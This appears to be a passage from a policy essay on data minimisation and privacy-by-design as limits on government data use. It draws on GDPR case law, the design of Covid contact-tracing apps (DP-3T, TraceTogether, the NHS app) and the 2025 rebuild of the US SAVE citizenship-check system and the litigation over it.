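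The Court required less of the legislation behind the request. Mikiver and Siitam regret that it never said clearly how detailed a statute must be before an authority can demand data in bulk. They read the judgment as allowing a general statute if each request comes with proper reasons. It may even allow an authority to act without any detailed rule if its reasons meet a higher standard. The Court didn't consider what the authority could do with the data after receiving them, because the Latvian court had asked only about the request.

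Mikiver and Siitam argue that screening large numbers of people for possible offenders needs its own law with detailed limits, and that only important interests can justify such screening. They imagine an authority that searches aerial photographs for fences built too close to a neighbouring building, which is a fire risk. Another authority might use the same photographs to find people who don't mow their lawns. The searches would be technically similar, so an engineer who built the first would probably also have built the second.

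### When the state sets the purpose

Both judgments depend on the purpose of the data, and for a public database the state usually writes that purpose itself. This is the main weakness of data minimisation as a limit on governments. A tax office that may collect data "to ensure that people pay their taxes" can justify collecting far more than one that may only "check the tax on used-car sales", and both can truthfully report that they collect only what they need. Article 6(3) of the GDPR doesn't require the law to spell out a purpose for every public task, as long as the processing is necessary for the task. The US Privacy Act has a similar gap, since it ties what an agency may keep to purposes set by statute or presidential order.

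The GDPR and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still require a law that permits such processing to be proportionate and clear enough for people to foresee how it will affect them. Courts sometimes enforce this strictly. Mikiver and Siitam cite a Dutch ruling of February 2020 that suspended automated risk assessment for tax fraud and breaches of labour law. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found Hesse's rules on police data analysis unconstitutional because they were too general, as it had with earlier laws on number-plate readers.

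These cases suggest that constitutional and human rights law does more than data minimisation to restrain broad purposes. But judges usually intervene after a system is running, and they can take a long time. Huber asked for his data to be deleted in July 2000, and the EU Court ruled in December 2008.

### Legal routes to reuse

A narrow purpose can also widen later. Despite purpose limitation, the GDPR gives governments two ways to use existing data for a new purpose.

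One way a controller can justify using personal data for a new purpose is to conclude that this purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists what the controller must consider, including the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The other is legislation, which under the same article can permit even an incompatible use if this is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society for one of the aims listed in Article 23. These broad aims include national security, fighting crime, public health and taxation. Article 23 also lets a law restrict people's data protection rights and the corresponding principles in Article 5. In Germany, for example, the tax authorities may withhold details of their risk-management systems if publishing them could endanger the uniformity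 and legality of taxation. A law under Article 23 must contain specific provisions, where relevant, on matters such as its purposes, the categories of data, storage periods and safeguards against abuse.

Legal commentators disagree about how these articles fit together, and Mikiver and Siitam criticise the Court for adding to the confusion. In the Latvian case, the Court relied on Article 23 without explaining why it did not apply Article 6(4). Whichever reading is right, a parliament can make function creep lawful. Requiring it to do so openly, with written safeguards, still protects people better than letting officials quietly change how they use a database.

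### Criticisms of the design duty

Bygrave, a law professor in Oslo, predicted in 2017 that Article 25 would have only limited influence on how people build systems. One reason was that its language is so general that authorities would struggle to impose heavy penalties for violations, and controllers had few other incentives to comply. Engineers would also struggle to understand the wording, which Bygrave compares to encryption for anyone without legal training.

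Bygrave also doubted that the duty reached the right people. Companies and standards bodies often make the basic design decisions long before any controller exists. The law seems to rely on controllers to create demand for privacy-friendly products, but in 2017 the market for these was small, and many buyers lacked the power to change it. Powerful businesses and governments also depend on practices that strong design limits would prevent. One of Bygrave's examples is police forces that want readable copies of encrypted messages.

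The EDPB's guidelines partly address the complaint about vagueness, since they include worked examples and lists of measures for controllers. But the examples involve organisations such as a bookshop, a bank, a courier and a hospital, and none covers a tax, welfare or police database, where the controller may have the most to gain from extra capability.

Bygrave quotes Koops and Leenes, two Dutch scholars who also doubt that privacy law can be written into code. They see Article 25's real value in making controllers keep privacy in mind whenever they define what a system must do. Bygrave largely agrees, adding that it would be unreasonable to expect detailed engineering guidance from legislation and that the article can at least start a conversation between lawyers and engineers. This defence is reasonable where organisations collect too much data out of habit, but weaker where a ministry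 has thought about privacy and wants the data anyway.

Human rights law may give the duty more force. Bygrave points to *I v Finland*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. A woman with HIV suspected that people at a public hospital had looked at her records without permission, but could not prove it because the hospital did not keep an adequate log of who had opened them. Finnish law entitled her to compensation for unlawful disclosure. The court held that compensation was not enough and that the state owed her "practical and effective protection" against unauthorised access. The judgment supports building limits into a system rather than relying on rules alone, at least for health data. However, it concerned access that the law forbade, so it offers little guidance on access that a government has authorised for itself.

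### Enforcement and proposed changes

Data protection authorities can issue warnings and reprimands, restrict or ban processing, and impose fines. The GDPR caps fines for breaching Article 25 at 10 million euros or, for a company, 2 percent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The caps for breaching the basic principles in Article 5 are twice as high. Each country decides whether and to what extent its authority may fine public bodies.

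The Netherlands allows such fines. In April 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration 3.7 million euros over a list of more than 270,000 people whom it had linked to possible fraud. The administration had no legal basis for the list and had not specified its purpose beforehand. Both failures breached the GDPR's basic principles, and such breaches are easier to prove than a poor design choice. A fine on a tax office also returns to the public budget, so an order to stop using a system is probably the stronger sanction.

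In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would keep the wording of Article 25 but change the definition of personal data, which determines what the article covers. Under the proposed definition, information is not personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. If one ministry held pseudonymised records and a separate agency kept the key, the ministry might have no duties under Article 25 for its copy, although a later government could order the agency to hand over the key.

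## Covid contact tracing with and without a central record

In 2020 several governments built phone-based systems to find people who had been near someone with Covid. Most of these systems used Bluetooth, the short-range radio in smartphones, to detect nearby phones, but they differed in how much the authorities could learn about who had met whom. They are therefore a natural experiment in separating a function from its capacity for abuse. The experiment is rough because the countries had different laws and epidemics, and because some wanted only to warn people while others wanted names for contact tracers to call.

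### How DP-3T works

Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing, or DP-3T, is a protocol for warning people without giving the authorities a record of their contacts. Members of a European initiative called PEPP-PT started it as a decentralised alternative, according to *Demystifying COVID-19 digital contact tracing* (2020). Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, describe three versions. The simplest has five steps:

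1. Each phone picks a random secret number, called a seed. Every day it replaces the seed by putting it through a hash, a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. In symbols, SK_t = H(SK_{t−1}), where SK_t is the seed for day t and H is the hash.
2. From the day's seed the phone calculates a set of random-looking identifiers and broadcasts them over Bluetooth in random order. If it changes identifier every 15 minutes, it needs 96 a day.
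3. Nearby phones store each identifier they receive, along with the date and the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance. They delete these records after 14 days.
4. When someone tests positive, the health authority authorises an upload. If the person agrees, their phone sends a central server the seed for the first day on which they were contagious. The phone then picks a new, unrelated seed.
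5. The server publishes the uploaded seed. Every other phone downloads it, recalculates the infected person's identifiers and looks for them among those it has stored. If the matches add up to enough close contact, the phone warns its owner.

A published seed from the day a person became contagious reveals their identifiers for that day and later days, but not earlier ones, because nobody can reverse the hash.

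An upload consists of a 32-byte seed and a 2-byte date, and contains nothing about the people the infected person met. The server's operator also can't tell who received a warning. Police with a court order would get only seeds that the server had already published, unless the server had logged the network addresses from which infected people's phones sent their uploads. Troncoso and colleagues recommend that the operator not log these addresses, so on this point the protocol relies on the operator following a rule.

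Apple and Google built a very similar system into their phones' operating systems for health authorities' apps to use. Its identifiers change every 10 to 20 minutes and come from a key that changes daily, as BBB National Programs' *Contact Tracing* (2020) explains. The NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales used this system from its launch in September 2020.

### What the central designs kept

PEPP-PT's own proposal for Germany, NeedToKnow, also had phones exchange numbers and store them locally. But the server knew which numbers each phone broadcast, and an infected person's phone uploaded the numbers it had received instead of those it had sent. Each upload would therefore have given the server a record of whom the infected person had been near and when. As more people tested positive, the operator could have joined these records into a growing map of the population's contacts. The map would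 have used pseudonyms, but Troncoso and colleagues warn that such maps are easy to re-identify. Troncoso and Lueks add that police could have asked for a suspect's numbers and followed the suspect with Bluetooth receivers.

Britain's first app had a similar design. Levy (2020), in *High level privacy and security design for NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, describes a server that gave each installation a permanent random number and could recover that number from anything the phone broadcast. Users who reported symptoms could send in a log of their encounters, which the phone kept for 28 days. The app asked for the first half of a postcode but no name. Britain tried this app on the Isle of Wight before launching the decentralised version nationally.

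Singapore's TraceTogether, the first national Bluetooth tracing system, recorded who its users were. *BlueTrace* (Bay, Kek and colleagues, 2020) explains that people registered with a phone number and the server issued their phones encrypted temporary identifiers. Each phone logged the identifiers it received from other phones. After a positive test, the user uploaded the log, and the health authority, which alone held the key, decrypted it and called the contacts. The central store held contact details, the key and the logs of infected people. A companion system, SafeEntry, recorded which premises people visited and when. These records were kept on a government server, according to a chart from Smart Nation, the government's digital programme.

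Germany's check-in app Luca was designed to give health authorities the names and phone numbers of a venue's visitors, but released them only under certain conditions.

### How police came to use TraceTogether and Luca

Singapore's government had told people that TraceTogether data would be used only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) lets police obtain any data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether data (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had made the earlier promise, confirmed this the next day, saying, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier" (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). Malay Mail (2021) reported that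 police had by then used the data once, in a murder investigation.

On 8 January the government acknowledged its error and promised legislation in a statement on the website of the digital ministry (MDDI), *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021). Parliament passed the law in February. It allows public agencies to use the data only for contact tracing, except in investigations and trials for seven categories of serious offence. According to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), these include terrorism, killing, kidnapping, rape and drug offences punishable by death, and an official who misuses the data faces a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison or both. The law overrides other statutes, so it left police with less power than before, but it also made permanent an exception that people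 had not known about when they signed up.

TraceTogether had several of DP-3T's protections. The log stayed encrypted on the user's phone or on a separate token, and the device deleted entries after 25 days. The government had also published the code. The police could still order someone involved in an investigation to hand over the device.

A DP-3T phone also contains a log that police could seize. Singapore's logs were useful to investigators because a central record connected identifiers to people. Balakrishnan (2021), in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*, told parliament that once the server had deleted a user's registration details, nobody could decrypt the data that user had exchanged with other devices. DP-3T has no such record, so police would find a list of numbers that no agency could turn into names. However, each phone stores its own recent seeds, so police who seized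 two phones could in principle recalculate one phone's identifiers and look for them in the other's log.

The two designs also differ in how their data is deleted. DP-3T's records expire after 14 days without anyone having to decide to delete them. In Singapore, the health ministry stopped uploads of Bluetooth data on 26 April 2022, according to MOH's *TraceTogether Data* (2023), but the government kept registration details in case a dangerous new variant appeared. Ministers declared the systems unnecessary only after 5 January 2024. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the government had deleted the data by 1 February, except for data in a murder case from May 2020, which police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence.

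In Germany, police used Luca to obtain the contact details of people who had visited particular venues. The officers were looking for witnesses to a crime, according to a January 2022 Washington Post report that Troncoso and Lueks cite. Luca had some protections against such use, but its purpose was to identify who had been at a venue at a given time. Once a system can do that for one authority, preventing other authorities from using it depends on rules.

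Warning a venue's visitors does not require a list like this. Users of the NHS app could scan a code at the door, and the app would alert them if the venue later turned out to have been risky.

### Why data minimisation misses the difference

The DP-3T designers estimate that a phone near 100 other phones in every 15-minute period for two weeks would store about 140,000 observations, taking up around 6 megabytes. A phone using a central system needs much the same log, because neither kind of system can work out who was exposed without a record of who was near whom. Both designs therefore gather similar amounts of contact data overall, and an agency could truthfully say of either that it collected only what contact tracing requires.

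The designs with and without a central record differ in where the data are stored and who can combine them, which is why Troncoso and Lueks consider data minimisation a necessary but insufficient test.

This result arguably depends on applying the test to the whole system. If the test covers only what the authority's server holds, DP-3T clearly does better. Its designers applied the test this way in 2020, when they cited Article 25 and listed data minimisation among the protocol's guarantees because the server receives so little data. But the principle doesn't define how much of the system to test, and an agency that wants a central record has no reason to test only the server.

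Even the narrower test can miss a capacity for abuse. Until someone tested positive, TraceTogether's server held no contact logs. A count of its data would have shown little more than a list of phone numbers, but the server also stored a key that could decrypt the log on any user's phone.

### Whether the decentralised design did its job

The fullest evidence comes from the NHS COVID-19 app. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers its use from 24 September to the end of December 2020. About 16.5 million people, 28 percent of the population, used the app regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings. About 6 percent of those warned later reported a positive test, close to the 6.9 percent among close contacts whom human tracers reached. For each infected person who agreed to tracing, the app found 4.4 contacts, compared with 1.8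 for manual tracing.

The study estimated the number of infections averted in two ways. One was a model based on the number of warnings, the share of recipients who were infected, and assumptions about how soon the warnings arrived and how well people quarantined. It gave an estimate of 284,000 cases averted (range 108,000 to 450,000). That is more than the roughly 100,000 infected people who got a warning, because preventing one infection also prevents the later ones it would have caused.

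The other was a statistical comparison of neighbouring local authorities with similar case numbers before the launch. Places with more app users had fewer cases afterwards, which implied that the app had averted 594,000 cases, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. About 1.9 million cases occurred in the period.

Nobody assigned the app to places at random, so the higher figure may partly reflect other differences between places, such as how careful people were. The model's estimate could also be too low if people kept their distance because they knew the app was running. Wymant and colleagues think the true figure probably lies between the two. After an update at the end of October 2020 made the app send 2.9 times as many warnings per infected user, the estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, which lends some support to the view that the app had a real effect.

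Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the model to the app's first year. For each day they multiplied five quantities:

- the number of warnings
- the share of recipients who were infected
- the share of their infectious period that remained before they would have found out some other way
- how far they cut their risky contacts
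- how many later infections would have followed from each one prevented

The result was about 1 million cases averted (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths averted (range 4,600 to 13,000), with the ranges reflecting different assumptions. The central estimate assumes that people cut their risky contacts by 60 percent after a warning, and by 40 percent once the Delta variant had arrived, but data on their actual behavior were scarce. The listed affiliations also include the UK Health Security Agency, which had absorbed the service that developed the app.

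The evidence is stronger that the warnings reached the right people. Throughout the year, users who had recently received a warning had at least 2.4 times other users' odds of reporting a positive test. The evidence from elsewhere is weaker. *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19*, a review of such apps, found some signs that they worked but concluded that their effect on transmission was still unclear.

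So a decentralised app can work, though none of these studies compares it with a central one. Singapore's government said that its digital tools, including SafeEntry, had cut the average time for contact tracing from four days to less than a day and a half. More than 80 percent of the population had the TraceTogether app or token by then. That is a substantial gain in speed, but it doesn't show whether a central record prevented more infections than a decentralised app would have.

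### What health authorities lost

Health authorities objected that a decentralised app would leave them without information they needed to fight the epidemic. Levy wrote that records of encounters from people with symptoms would help the NHS monitor and control the spread of the virus. Epidemiologists could see which kinds of contact led to infection and adjust the warnings, and clinicians could spot attempts to set off false alarms.

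In Singapore, Bay and colleagues wanted human tracers to see the data because Bluetooth doesn't show where a meeting took place. A short encounter in a badly ventilated room can matter more than a longer one outdoors. Tracers might also want to call the contacts of a patient's close relative before the relative has tested positive.

DP-3T's designers originally included a way to share data with researchers, but by late May 2020 they had removed it as a secondary purpose. They argued that proximity data can't show who infected whom, or whether the virus spread through surfaces or airborne particles. This answers the hope of mapping chains of infection well, since a central Bluetooth record would have the same gaps, but it answers Levy less well, because he mainly wanted to learn how risk varied with distance and time.

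The British evaluations show this loss. Kendall (2021), in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app*, wrote that the privacy-preserving design left the researchers with "very little data to work with". They could not tell how many contacts were notified by both the app and a human tracer, or whether one person had entered several positive tests on different days. The design therefore accounts for some of the uncertainty in their estimates. A central design did not guarantee good evidence either. Infections on the Isle of Wight fell markedly after the first, centralised app was introduced alongside other testing and tracing measures, but there were no data to separate the app's effect from theirs.

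The decentralised app still supplied daily totals, which were enough to evaluate it and to see the effect of the October update. A ministry that needed more could have asked volunteers to share their logs for a study and left everyone else's on their phones. But in Britain the ministry shared this decision with Google, Apple and the national data protection regulator, which all approved the data that the app collected. Limits that protect people from their government can therefore let two companies decide what information a health service may have.

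### The risks that remained

DP-3T did not remove every way of abusing contact tracing. Some of the remaining risks exist in any system that warns people, while others come from how DP-3T does it.

| Remaining risk | Comes from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who receives a warning guesses who was infected | Purpose | A warning reveals that a recent contact tested positive |
| An attacker runs many accounts, each for a short time, to find out when the contact happened | Purpose | Each account receives its own warning |
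| An attacker alters the app to log exact times and checks them against the published seeds | Design | Phones can do the matching only if they have infected users' identifiers |
| Someone with many Bluetooth receivers retraces an infected person's movements | Design | One seed links several days of identifiers |
| The server's operator identifies an infected person from a network address | Design | Real uploads come only from infected users |
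| Someone with a strong transmitter causes false warnings | Design | Bluetooth signal strength stands in for distance |

Reducing the tracking risk requires phones to download more data. Another version of DP-3T publishes the identifiers in a scrambled form that nobody can link to one another, and it lets patients leave out hours they consider sensitive. For Germany, with 6,294 new cases a day, Troncoso and colleagues calculated that each phone would have to download about 17 megabytes a day, compared with 0.2 for the simplest version. A compromise that uses a new seed every few hours would need about 3. Apple and Google's system uses one key per day, so identifiers can be linked only within a single day.

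*Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) concludes that DP-3T reveals too much about infected users to the public. It cites an analysis by Serge Vaudenay, who argues that decentralisation creates new ways to attack privacy. The criticism is partly right. Central systems don't publish infected people's identifiers, so a curious neighbour has less information for working out who is infected. DP-3T's designers concede that it could expose people whom an attacker sees regularly but doesn't know well, such as a supermarket cashier or someone on the same bus.

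With the simplest version, a neighbour with technical skill could try this without preparation by comparing the dates stored in the app with what they know about who was around on those days. Altering the app beforehand to log exact times would improve their chances. They could identify only people who had come within radio range, but the operator of a central system can look up the contacts of every infected user in the country, using records that the system produces in normal operation. DP-3T also compares well on false warnings, because in most central designs an infected person can send someone a false warning without any radio equipment, by adding that person's identifiers to an upload.

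## The US citizenship check SAVE: from single lookups to whole voter rolls

Police could use Singapore's TraceTogether records without any change to the system, but the role of the American citizenship check SAVE grew much larger in 2025 because the government rebuilt it. SAVE, short for Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements, is an online service of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress ordered its creation in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of noncitizens applying for public benefits. For almost four decades, officials could look up only one person at a time. After the rebuild, many states submitted their entire voter rolls.

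### What the old system could do

An official using the old SAVE entered a number that DHS had issued to a person, such as an alien registration number. The service searched immigration records at DHS and some at the State and Justice Departments, then reported the person's status. The official's agency decided whether the person qualified for a benefit. States could also check voters this way and had signed agreements to do so since 2005.

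These limits suited the original job, because noncitizens applying for benefits usually have an immigration number they can supply. Most people born in the United States have none, so SAVE generally couldn't look them up unless they had dealt with DHS in some other way, such as by sponsoring an immigrant. This design kept most American citizens out of reach whatever the rules on access were, though nobody seems to have chosen it to protect privacy.

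### The three changes of 2025

In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told DHS to give state and local officials free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship. It also told the Social Security Administration (SSA) to open its databases to election officials. The new SAVE started on 22 May. Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, a federal district court ruling on the new system, identified three main changes:

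| | Before May 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Those with immigration records | Also US-born citizens in SSA's files |
| Identifier | A DHS number | Also a full or partial Social Security number |
| People per request | One | A whole list, uploaded as a file |

SSA's master file holds the names, birth dates, birthplaces, citizenship codes and death records of people with Social Security numbers, including most Americans. Connecting SAVE to this file extended its lookups from immigrants to almost anyone. Once SAVE accepted Social Security numbers, election offices could search these records without a voter's immigration number, which they often don't have.

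Bulk upload removed a purely practical limit on how many voters officials could check. If a clerk needed one minute to enter each voter, checking the 18 million people on Texas's roll would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work.

Bulk upload and searches by Social Security number together let a state compare its entire voter roll with federal records. With bulk upload alone, a state could have checked only the voters whose immigration numbers it had. An election office that could search by Social Security number but not upload in bulk could have checked each new applicant but not, in practice, the whole roll.

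### Who learns what

A bulk check of voters works like this:

1. The state fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth, full or partial Social Security number and the reason for the check, and uploads it to SAVE.
2. DHS passes the details to SSA, which compares them with its master file.
3. SSA tells DHS whether the details match, and sends the person's citizenship code, state or country of birth, whether they have died, and any immigration number on file. If the state supplied only part of a Social Security number, SSA adds the rest.
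4. If SSA's record doesn't confirm citizenship but an immigration number is available, SAVE searches other federal systems, and an analyst may review the case.
5. The state receives an answer such as "U.S. Citizen", "Deceased" or a request for more information.

The state therefore gets something close to a yes or no. DHS, in the middle, receives far more, including the birthplaces of millions of voters who were never in its files. If DHS keeps these replies, a later official could list the registered voters born in a particular country, an ability that checking citizenship doesn't require.

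A March 2026 executive order directs DHS to compile a "Citizenship List" for each state, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that agencies are to use SAVE data and other federal records for the lists. SAVE, which was built to answer questions about individuals, would then help produce a register of adult citizens.

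A group of states challenged that order and won in a lower court, but the Supreme Court lifted the block on 24 August in *Trump v. California* (2026). The justices thought a court probably could not hear the states' claims, and they did not decide whether the order was lawful. In late September federal officials indicated that work on the lists was continuing, and the project still faced a legal challenge.

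### The government's case

In September 2026, Solicitor General Sauer, the government's lawyer in the Supreme Court, argued in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* that the old SAVE could not do what the law requires. A 1996 statute requires DHS to answer when a state agency asks about the citizenship of "any individual" in its jurisdiction for a lawful purpose. States often lack the immigration number that the old system needed, and citizens by birth don't have one. Federal law also requires states to keep their voter rolls accurate. Five states sued DHS in 2024 and 2025, before the rebuild, because the old system couldn't handle most of their queries.

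Sauer added that the new system handled more than a million requests a day, and that about 1,350 agencies use SAVE for voting, benefits, licences and other purposes. Returning to the old version would leave them all with a slower tool that could confirm fewer people's citizenship.

The argument about identifiers is strong, because a system that can't look up people born in the United States is of little use if a state may ask about any voter. But the argument supports access to SSA's records more than it supports bulk upload. The number of requests shows only that agencies like the new tool, and most of the requests apparently had nothing to do with elections. Federal agencies alone had submitted more than 298 million, compared with roughly 65 million checks on voters.

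### Why a small error rate still matters

SSA's citizenship records are sometimes out of date. An immigrant may get a Social Security number years before becoming a citizen, and doesn't have to report the change until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit. SSA warned that the information is accurate for its own programmes but may not be current for other uses. DHS also warned of "incomplete or false results" in its internal privacy reviews in July and September 2025.

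SAVE can correct some of these errors by searching immigration records, but only if it has the person's immigration number. Without it, SAVE may prompt the state to resubmit the request with the number, which the state probably doesn't have, or to ask the voter for proof.

According to Sauer's application, which relies on a government filing of 1 July 2026, the new SAVE had by then confirmed more than 65 million voters in 26 states as citizens and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens. The flagged voters were about one in 2,270.

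Results from Texas give some idea of how many flags were wrong. The state ran its roll of 18 million voters through SAVE, which flagged 2,724. County officials gave these people 30 days to prove their citizenship and removed anyone who didn't respond in time. The state later found that about 20 percent were citizens and reinstated them, Texas Public Radio reports. The state referred 117 people, about 4 percent, for investigation of possible noncitizen voting. In Travis County, an investigation cited in the court case found that 25 percent of those flagged had already proved their citizenship.

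Twenty percent of 2,724 is about 545 people, or one in 33,000 of the voters checked. An official could truthfully call this a very low error rate, even though one flag in five was wrong. The true share of wrong flags may be higher, since some people who never answered the letter may also have been citizens. If 20 percent of the flags in all 26 states were wrong, about 5,700 citizens would have been flagged, though states differ in how they check results.

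The gap between the two rates comes from how rare noncitizens are on voter rolls. Suppose a check catches every noncitizen and wrongly flags one citizen in 10,000. If a benefits office runs it on 1,000 applicants, half of them noncitizens, it flags the 500 noncitizens and most likely nobody else, so a caseworker can rely on a flag. If a state runs the same check on 10 million voters, 1,000 of them noncitizens, it flags those 1,000 and about 1,000 citizens, so about half the flags are wrong.

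If *p* is the share of noncitizens among the people checked and *f* is the share of citizens wrongly flagged, the share of flags that are wrong is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + p]. The error rate *f* depends on the quality of the records, and *p* depends on whom the user checks. Moving from benefit applicants to whole voter rolls makes *p* far smaller, so a larger share of flags is wrong even if the records stay the same.

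The outdated records belong to people who became citizens after getting a Social Security number, so the error rate among naturalised citizens must be much higher than one in 33,000. The groups that sued over SAVE say the government has never published an error rate.

Sauer replied that no court had found the new SAVE less accurate than the old one, which could confirm fewer citizens. The new version may well be at least as accurate for any single request. But the number of people wrongly flagged also depends on the number of requests, so a more accurate check run on 65 million voters can harm more people than a less accurate one that few states used.

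Sauer also argued that SAVE only reports that it couldn't confirm someone's citizenship, never that the person is a noncitizen, and that the states decide what to do next. DHS's standard agreement does require states to give voters notice and a chance to respond before removing them. But under the same agreement, states must contact every voter whom SAVE doesn't confirm, so DHS should expect those voters to receive letters.

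The flags still have some value. Up to about 2,200 of those in Texas may have been correct, and checking individual applications might never have found these people. But a flag is only a reason to look further, and a state relies on it too heavily when it treats silence after 30 days as proof that someone is not a citizen.

### What the Privacy Act requires

In the 1960s, officials proposed a federal data centre that would combine different agencies' records on each person, probably by Social Security number. The public reacted angrily, Congress held hearings, and the idea died. The Privacy Act of 1974 grew out of that dispute. It limits what federal agencies may do with records about individuals:

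- An agency may not disclose a record, even to another agency, without the person's written consent, unless an exception applies.
- One exception covers a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must also have described the use in a published notice.
- The agency must announce a new use at least 30 days in advance and let the public comment.
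- Records must be accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to treat people fairly.

A 1988 amendment requires agencies to have a written agreement before they match their computer records, and makes clear that it doesn't authorise a national data bank.

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. They argued that the new SAVE was such a data bank and that Congress had never approved it. Sooknanan agreed that the new system broke the Privacy Act. SSA had collected its data to administer benefits and establish who may work, and the judge saw no connection between those purposes and checking voters. DHS and SSA had also run the system for five months before publishing notices, which took effect before anyone could comment. A DHS review had described the changes as "not in compliance" with the Act.

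Sauer defined the original purpose much more broadly. He argued that Social Security numbers exist to identify people and that SAVE uses them to match each answer to the right person. Gregory Katsas, an appeals judge who later sided with the government, also thought Sooknanan had defined the purpose too narrowly. But a purpose defined as broadly as Sauer's could cover almost anything. His argument also justifies using the number better than it justifies using the citizenship code, which SSA didn't collect to identify anyone.

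The Privacy Act has weak enforcement provisions. For most violations it offers individuals only damages, and only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. To stop the new SAVE altogether, the plaintiffs relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. The government says they may not use it to get around the Privacy Act's limits.

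### The litigation

Sooknanan at first refused to suspend the new system, ruling in November 2025 that the plaintiffs hadn't shown irreparable harm. By the time of the full ruling, Texas had challenged four naturalised citizens in the League and cancelled some of their registrations.

On 22 June 2026 Sooknanan set aside the new SAVE. Besides the Privacy Act violations, the judge found that SAVE broke a confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act and that the agencies had adopted it without proper reasoning. The judge also thought the agencies had broken the Privacy Act's accuracy requirements, but did not base the decision on that.

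DHS switched off the new functions and appealed. It had also settled a case brought by Florida and joined by Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, promising to keep bulk upload and searches by Social Security number. On 7 July a Florida judge ordered DHS to keep that promise, so it restored some functions only for those four states.

The government lost again on 4 September, when two of three D.C. Circuit judges declined to suspend Sooknanan's ruling during the appeal in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Their opinion, which Sauer attached to his application, concerned the Social Security Act and left the Privacy Act questions open. The government had raised its main arguments about the confidentiality rule only after losing in the lower court. The two judges declined to excuse the delay and doubted that the arguments would succeed anyway. They also sped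 up the appeal, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*.

On 25 September the Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend the ruling. Its order in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) allows the new SAVE to operate until the appeal is over and the justices have dealt with any request to hear the case, but does not finally decide whether the system is lawful. Reichmann explains in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* that the majority thought the government would probably win because of the 1996 statute. Parts of that statute apply "notwithstanding" other laws, and Sauer had argued that this wording overrides both the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act.

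The majority expected its decision to have limited effect on the November elections, because federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election. But states may look into individual voters during that period, and Sooknanan's ruling prevented them from using the new SAVE to do so. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in dissent, objected that the Court was interpreting two provisions for the first time without full briefing or argument, and was ignoring the harm to eligible voters.

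Individual inquiries don't require bulk upload. The majority's example of harm would have supported restoring searches by Social Security number alone, but the order restored the whole system. Sooknanan had noted that the government never properly asked the court to consider the changes separately, but a builder can still separate them.

### Narrower ways to check voters

Verifying that every voter is a citizen requires a record of every citizen. A search for noncitizens on the voter roll could instead start from DHS's own immigration files, which leave out most citizens. With private set intersection, a state could find the people who appear both on its roll and in those files without giving DHS the rest of the roll. This would miss noncitizens whom DHS has no record of. It would also need reliable matching, which is difficult because many people share a name and birth date, and DHS's older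 files often lack Social Security numbers.

**A state could check each person only once, when they apply to register.** Few people lose their citizenship, so one successful check could stand for good. The state could no longer check people already on the roll, and would have to rely on the statement of citizenship they made when they registered. Checks might also fail more often than they would for a whole roll, because many new citizens register soon after naturalising, when their SSA records are most likely to be out of date. But an applicant expects paperwork and can show a naturalisation certificate, whereas a long-standing voter may miss a letter. The form could also ask for written consent to the check, which would permit disclosure under the Privacy Act, though the Social Security Act might still forbid it.

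Rolls do need repeated checks for deaths. That is a separate purpose, and it doesn't require citizenship data.

An election office could send SAVE only the names of voters whose citizenship it has reason to doubt, such as those who told another state office that they weren't citizens. A larger share of the people checked would then be noncitizens, so a larger share of the flags would be correct. This approach would miss noncitizens who had left no such sign, which is the usual argument for searching everyone's records, including telephone records. A state that does check everyone can still look for proof of citizenship in its own files before sending letters. Those files may have held proof for a quarter of the people flagged in Travis County, who would not have needed a letter.

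**A yes or no from SSA.** States already receive little more than a yes or no, so the change would have to come earlier, with SSA telling DHS only whether it could confirm citizenship. DHS would then no longer learn where millions of citizens were born. But SAVE uses the immigration number in SSA's file to search 16 other federal systems, and these searches can confirm citizenship when SSA's record is out of date. Without them, states would send more letters to naturalised citizens. SSA could instead send DHS only a "yes" when it can confirm citizenship, and include the immigration number when it can't.

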